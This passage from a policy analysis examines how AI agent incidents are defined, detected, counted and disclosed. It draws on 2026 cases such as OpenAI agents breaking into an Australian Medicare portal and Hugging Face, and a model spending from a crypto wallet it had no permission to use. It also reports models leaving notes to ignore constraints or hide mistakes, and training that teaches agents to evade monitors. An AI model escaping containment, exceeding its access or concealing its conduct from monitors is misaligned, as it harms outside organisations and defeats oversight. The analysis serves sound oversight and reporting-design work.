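- EU serious incident: one of the four results in Article 3(49), leaving aside the dispute over the research exclusion
- NIST security incident: either condition of the federal definition
- boundary crossed: any containment failure, including one through a connection left open by mistake
- harm or near miss: harm of any kind, or a near miss

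| Event | Physical harm | EU serious incident | NIST security incident | Boundary crossed | Harm or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: failed request, 8 May | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| OpenAI: agents' message board, May | No | No | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| OpenAI: control of package server, 26 June | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion, July | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
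| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 break-in, January | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: malicious package on PyPI | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AISI: malicious code proposed on GitHub | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Anthropic: false police tip, 18 July | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Invented: deleted orders | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **0** | **0–4** | **4–9** | **5–8** | **7–9** |

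The doubtful cells are uncertain for different reasons. Under EU law, the break-ins count only if they seriously harmed property or breached rules that protect people's rights, and the deleted orders count only if data is property and the loss was serious. Under the NIST definition, the answer for the failed request and the rejected GitHub code depends on how "imminently" is read. For the message board, it depends on whether OpenAI had a written rule against it, and for the police tip, on whether a false statement damages a system's integrity. The deleted orders are doubtful under this definition because an agent with a valid login may not have acted "without lawful authority".

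The boundary column has fewer doubtful cells. One concerns a failed attempt, and the other two concern limits that the operator had assumed but not stated. In the last column, the failed request and the message board are doubtful because harm would have required several more steps.

The same nine events therefore give totals from zero to nine, depending on the definition. Only the physical harm column has no doubtful cells, because nobody was hurt. A company could apply that definition without legal advice, but a regulator using it in 2026 would have learned nothing, because it counts none of the events.

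The choice of definition also favours some developers over others. Developers whose agents mostly make destructive mistakes, like the deleted orders, would look best under a boundary-based definition. A harm-based definition would favour those whose agents enter other people's systems without damaging them.

Fourteen of the 45 cells are doubtful, so much depends on the judgment of the person filling in the form. A developer that settled every doubt in its own favour would report four NIST incidents, while a cautious one would report nine, and neither would have clearly broken the rule. This difference is proportionally about as large as the increase in recorded runway incursions when the FAA changed its definition.

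### From events to reports

Two developers can agree on how to classify every event and still publish different totals. After an event happens, someone has to notice it, decide that it meets the definition, and send the report. The number of reports is therefore

reports = events × share detected × share classified as reportable × share disclosed.

Suppose a developer's agents cause 200 events in a year. The developer detects 30 per cent of them, classifies half of those as reportable and discloses 80 per cent of the reportable ones. The next year, it halves the number of events by training better models and doubles the share it detects by doubling its monitoring. A rival classifies events the same way but makes neither improvement and monitors much less.

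| | Events | Detected | Reportable | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, first year | 200 | 60 (30%) | 30 | 24 |
| Developer, second year | 100 | 60 (60%) | 30 | 24 |
| Rival, second year | 200 | 30 (15%) | 15 | 12 |

The developer files 24 reports in both years, although its agents have become twice as safe. In the second year, the rival's agents cause twice as many events as the developer's, but the rival files half as many reports. Ranking the companies by their report totals would put them in the wrong order.

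Closer monitoring tends to turn up smaller events, so a developer that detects a larger share of events may classify a smaller share of them as reportable. Developers can also report things that turn out not to be events. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by 26 September, but a notice does not prove a break-in. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) explains that OpenAI also sends notices when it can't tell whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public.

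OpenAI listed six incidents on a new disclosure page on 16 September and had listed 19 a month later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the 19 had happened in May or June, so the increase mainly reflects later searching and publishing. It is not evidence that OpenAI's agents behaved worse in September than in June.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should raise the share of events it detects. It has also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should reduce the number of successful crossings. The total it records could therefore rise or fall, and a fall would not show that the models had become less likely to attempt crossings.

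Outside researchers can estimate the share of events a developer detects by running an independent search. If they find ten events and the developer had already recorded four of them, the developer probably detects about 40 per cent of events like those. The estimate will be too high if both searches tend to find the same easy-to-spot cases.

The comparison requires the developer's internal records, because the developer may have detected events it has not disclosed. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes outside research that found attacks OpenAI had not disclosed, including attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had missed these attacks or had found them and not yet published them.

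### What to count, and out of how many

The Hugging Face intrusion could count as one event, five or about 700, depending on whether the definition counts campaigns, services or agents. It was a single campaign in which about 700 agents took part. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, the agents also got into four other services.

Companies already count incidents differently. OpenAI found 27 notes in which a model had told its future self to ignore its usual constraints, and published them as one incident. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during one test, and press reports counted three incidents. If Google had grouped events by behaviour, as OpenAI did, it might have reported one.

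*OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts four Australian agencies, but TechSpot reports only one confirmed case of unauthorised access, at a Medicare statistics portal. The agents dealt with public information on the other sites. Both counts are accurate, but they leave very different impressions.

Counting agents makes a large test look worse than a small one with the same fault, but counting only campaigns hides the difference between an attack by 700 agents and an attack by one. A reporting form could count campaigns and have separate fields for the number of agents, runs and affected organisations. Developers need much of this information anyway to notify those organisations.

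A total also needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can greatly change the incident rate. Anthropic's July search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included a large amount of activity in which an agent had little chance of attacking anyone.

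OpenAI's security team reviewed "billions" of training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Dividing 19 incidents by billions of runs would give a reassuringly low rate, but that rate would be a poor measure of the risk from an agent with hacking skills and an internet connection. A developer could also lower the rate by running millions of easy tasks.

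A better denominator is the number of runs in which an agent had the opportunity to do what the report describes. In AISI's test, where every agent had internet access, 10 of 122 runs included an unauthorised action. But an operator can count opportunities only if it knows about them. Anthropic believed its agents were offline during the tests that led to their four break-ins, so a count made at the time would have found no opportunities to reach outsiders.

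### What the companies did

The incentives around reporting are easy to describe in theory. The 2026 record shows what companies did and when, but has much less evidence about why they did it.

#### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia tried and failed to get unpublished data from the country's health statistics institute. It then turned to a portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server, where it read parts of the program files and settings and left a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials.

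Information Age's account of the tabled documents gives these dates, in Australian time:

| Date | What happened | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | At least 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first dealt with the email | 1 |
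| 15 September | Staff confirmed that the flaw existed | 4 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened it. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before the email. But none of the American state laws would have started that deadline, because their definitions probably exclude a break-in that injured nobody and exposed no sensitive records.

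OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff began by checking whether the vulnerability was real. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials first heard of the breach nine days after the email. If OpenAI had opened the email by saying that its agent had broken in, they might have heard sooner, but that is a guess.

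These dates don't establish a motive. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI said it waited to complete its internal investigation and should have shared preliminary findings earlier. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The delay is also consistent with wanting to limit bad publicity, but if OpenAI had been determined to hide the breach, it probably would not have emailed the agency at all.

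The tabled messages show Australian government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to reveal it. If a rule sends reports only to officials, those officials decide when the public finds out.

#### Google and the press inquiry

Irregular, which ran the test in which Gemini entered three companies' systems, says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Sabin (2026) writes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September, the day The Wall Street Journal reported them. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public only when the newspaper asked for comment.

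Google had made sure the three companies knew, so those with the strongest claim to know learned of the incident before the public did. Google also says Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real. If Google kept quiet because it saw no damage, as press reports suggest, it was using a harm-based definition to decide on public disclosure, although no law had required it to choose one.

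Google would probably have stayed silent for longer without the newspaper's question, though nobody outside the company can be sure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed similar incidents linked to Irregular. At the end of August, a public count based on company announcements would have included none from Google, even though its incidents had happened in May and, according to Irregular, had the same cause as the other companies'.

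#### OpenAI's disclosure page

OpenAI set up its disclosure page after outside researchers and journalists revealed in early September that its agents had been using a German programming wiki as a message board. The company had promised a disclosure framework in response, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

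Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case for safety staff to review. OpenAI aims to publish ready cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Fried and Sabin report that complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. This delay is understandable because publishing a flaw before its owner has fixed it could help an attacker, but it affects many of the events outsiders most need to hear about. Employees who think managers have wrongly decided against disclosure can appeal to senior leaders.

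In the post that introduced the page, OpenAI justified it by saying that decisions about AI development need evidence that outsiders can examine (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Embarrassment over the wiki probably mattered too, but the page is useful whichever motive was stronger.

The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI could publish less whenever it wished. Its disclosures have nevertheless included unflattering cases that would have been hard for outsiders to find. In one case, to complete a task, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The payment happened on 26 June, and OpenAI found it in September.

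#### Investigations after disclosure

Arnold and Llerena predicted in July that while reporting remained voluntary, companies that volunteered information would attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Some later events fit this prediction. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, although it may not have had to. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) describes the company as apologetic there.

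But the order of events does not prove that disclosure caused the scrutiny. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so an investigation might have followed anyway. In Australia, OpenAI drew criticism partly for telling the government late. A company that watched both cases could conclude that disclosing an incident hurts the company, or that disclosing it late hurts more.

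Whether a developer announces an incident probably depends on how likely it thinks exposure is. Suppose announcing an incident costs a developer $10 million in legal work and lost business, and having a journalist reveal it costs $40 million. A developer that cared only about money would announce the incident if it put the chance of exposure above one in four. If the law added a $40 million fine for concealing an incident, that threshold would fall to one in eight.

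A fine for failing to report deters concealment only if somebody might find out, so independent searches and whistleblower protection strengthen a reporting duty. A safe harbour also encourages disclosure by reducing its legal consequences.

### Whether a legal duty changes behaviour

The effect of a reporting duty is hard to measure because the duty also changes how much gets reported. If notifications double after a law requires companies to tell people about data breaches, the cause may be more breaches, better detection, or less concealment. A convincing study would need an outcome that the companies do not report themselves, such as fraud recorded by banks.

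Medicine offers a better test because HHS OIG's reviewers counted harm independently. Their 2025 study found that hospitals failed to send most of the required reports on events their own systems had captured, which suggests that a duty to report is not enough on its own. In the formula's terms, the hospitals detected these events, but most dropped out at classification or disclosure.

The study doesn't show how AI developers would respond to a reporting duty, since a developer can search its agents' transcripts automatically and has far fewer staff who decide what to report.

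The American AI reporting laws are too new to settle the question, and their shared definition is so narrow that developers might file hardly any reports even if they all complied fully. A broader reporting duty would give researchers more reports to study, which would be especially useful if developers also had to state how many runs they had searched.

### Ways to game a reporting line

Developers can lower their counts of containment failures without making their agents safer, sometimes without dishonesty. Each of these methods can be countered, but every remedy has drawbacks.

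#### Searching less

A developer can't report an event it never finds, and searching is expensive. OpenAI was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). TechSpot reports that the work used about 7,000 advanced AI chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. A company that pays for such a search ends up with more organisations to notify and apologise to.

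Badly designed rules make the problem worse. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess risks less carefully, or not at all, if only a risk assessment can trigger a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment.

The obvious remedy is to require a minimum level of monitoring and have an auditor test it. The auditor could plant simulated break-ins among the transcripts and measure what share the developer finds. The planted cases would have to resemble real ones, including kinds nobody has seen before. Searching would also be harder for small developers to afford, so the requirement would need to depend on what each developer's agents can do and access.

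Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that a company does not suffer for finding problems. That would encourage companies to look for problems, but a regulator with only combined figures could not check that victims had been told or ask about a particular case.

#### Relabelling an escape as a misconfiguration

If developers have to report only escapes, they have a reason to describe an event as a set-up fault instead. Often either description is defensible. For example, OpenAI's agents exploited a real flaw in the package server, but people had also given agents in separate sandboxes a shared login to a server with internet access.

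Two events at OpenAI on 19 July show how fine the distinction can be. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes agents that exploited a flaw to get out of the computer meant to confine them, and others that stole credentials and tampered with OpenAI's cloud systems. The first event is plainly an escape, but a company could describe the second as poor password security, although it may have been just as dangerous.

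Labels also shape public statements. Meta said in August that its own incident linked to Irregular had not involved a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). The headline used the word "breakout" for Google's case, which Irregular attributes to the same issue. A reader could therefore think that the two companies had suffered different kinds of failure, even though there is no sign that Meta's statement was false.

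The remedy is to make both kinds of incident reportable and record the cause separately, so that relabeling an incident does not remove the report. Regulators would then receive more reports of trivial incidents, such as an agent loading a harmless web page through a connection someone forgot to close, and would need a quick way to set them aside.

#### Splitting and merging events

If incidents only count above a certain size, developers have a reason to split large ones into smaller ones. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to harm from "a single incident", so a developer could describe a large campaign as several unrelated incidents, each below the limit. Publishing the total number of incidents gives developers a reason to merge them instead, because one incident looks better than 27. The same company might do both, depending on which number mattered in each case.

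A rule could require developers to group events that share a cause, as the EU already does for some repeated cybersecurity incidents, and to list each event in the group. That would remove most of the benefit of splitting or merging events. But developers may not know the cause until long after the reporting deadline. In May, two groups of OpenAI's agents used leaked Hugging Face tokens, and OpenAI has found no evidence linking the later group to the July intrusion. An investigator with only the first few days' evidence could reasonably have grouped them together. The deadline would have to run from the first event in a group, and the regulator would have to accept corrections to the count without treating them as admissions of fault.

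#### Training away the visible attempts

The most worrying way to reduce a total can be unintentional. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a monitor catches it overstepping, the model can improve its score by ceasing to overstep or by overstepping where the monitor doesn't detect it, and either change reduces the number of reports.

Suppose agents overstep 100 times and the monitor catches 60. After training, they overstep 80 times and the monitor catches 12. Reported cases fall by 80 per cent, but actual cases fall by only 20 per cent, and undetected cases rise from 40 to 68.

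In an essay that Forlini quoted in October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that when a scoring program misses cheating, "it pays out anyway", and the cheating becomes more likely. OpenAI has disclosed an example of concealment that arose during training, in which GPT-5.6 Sol left notes for its future self with instructions such as "Be transparent only if asked". The notes show that a model can learn to hide mistakes without its developer wanting it to, but they do not show that penalties for getting caught produced the concealment.

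A strict boundary-based definition creates both good and bad incentives. If every crossing leads to a report, patching the sandbox isn't enough, so a developer has a good reason to train models that don't look for a way out. But it also has a reason to train against whatever its monitors catch, because that is the easiest way to stop the reports.

One remedy is to keep some monitors out of training and use them only to measure the result. If counts from the training monitors fall steeply and counts from the separate ones do not, the model has probably learned to avoid detection. Outside testers could also run their own monitors, with logs that the agents can't access. Keeping monitors out of training means the developer loses a useful training signal and leaves in place some bad behaviour that it could have trained away. The separate monitors also gradually become less useful if the developer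 keeps choosing the models that score best on them, so somebody has to replace them.
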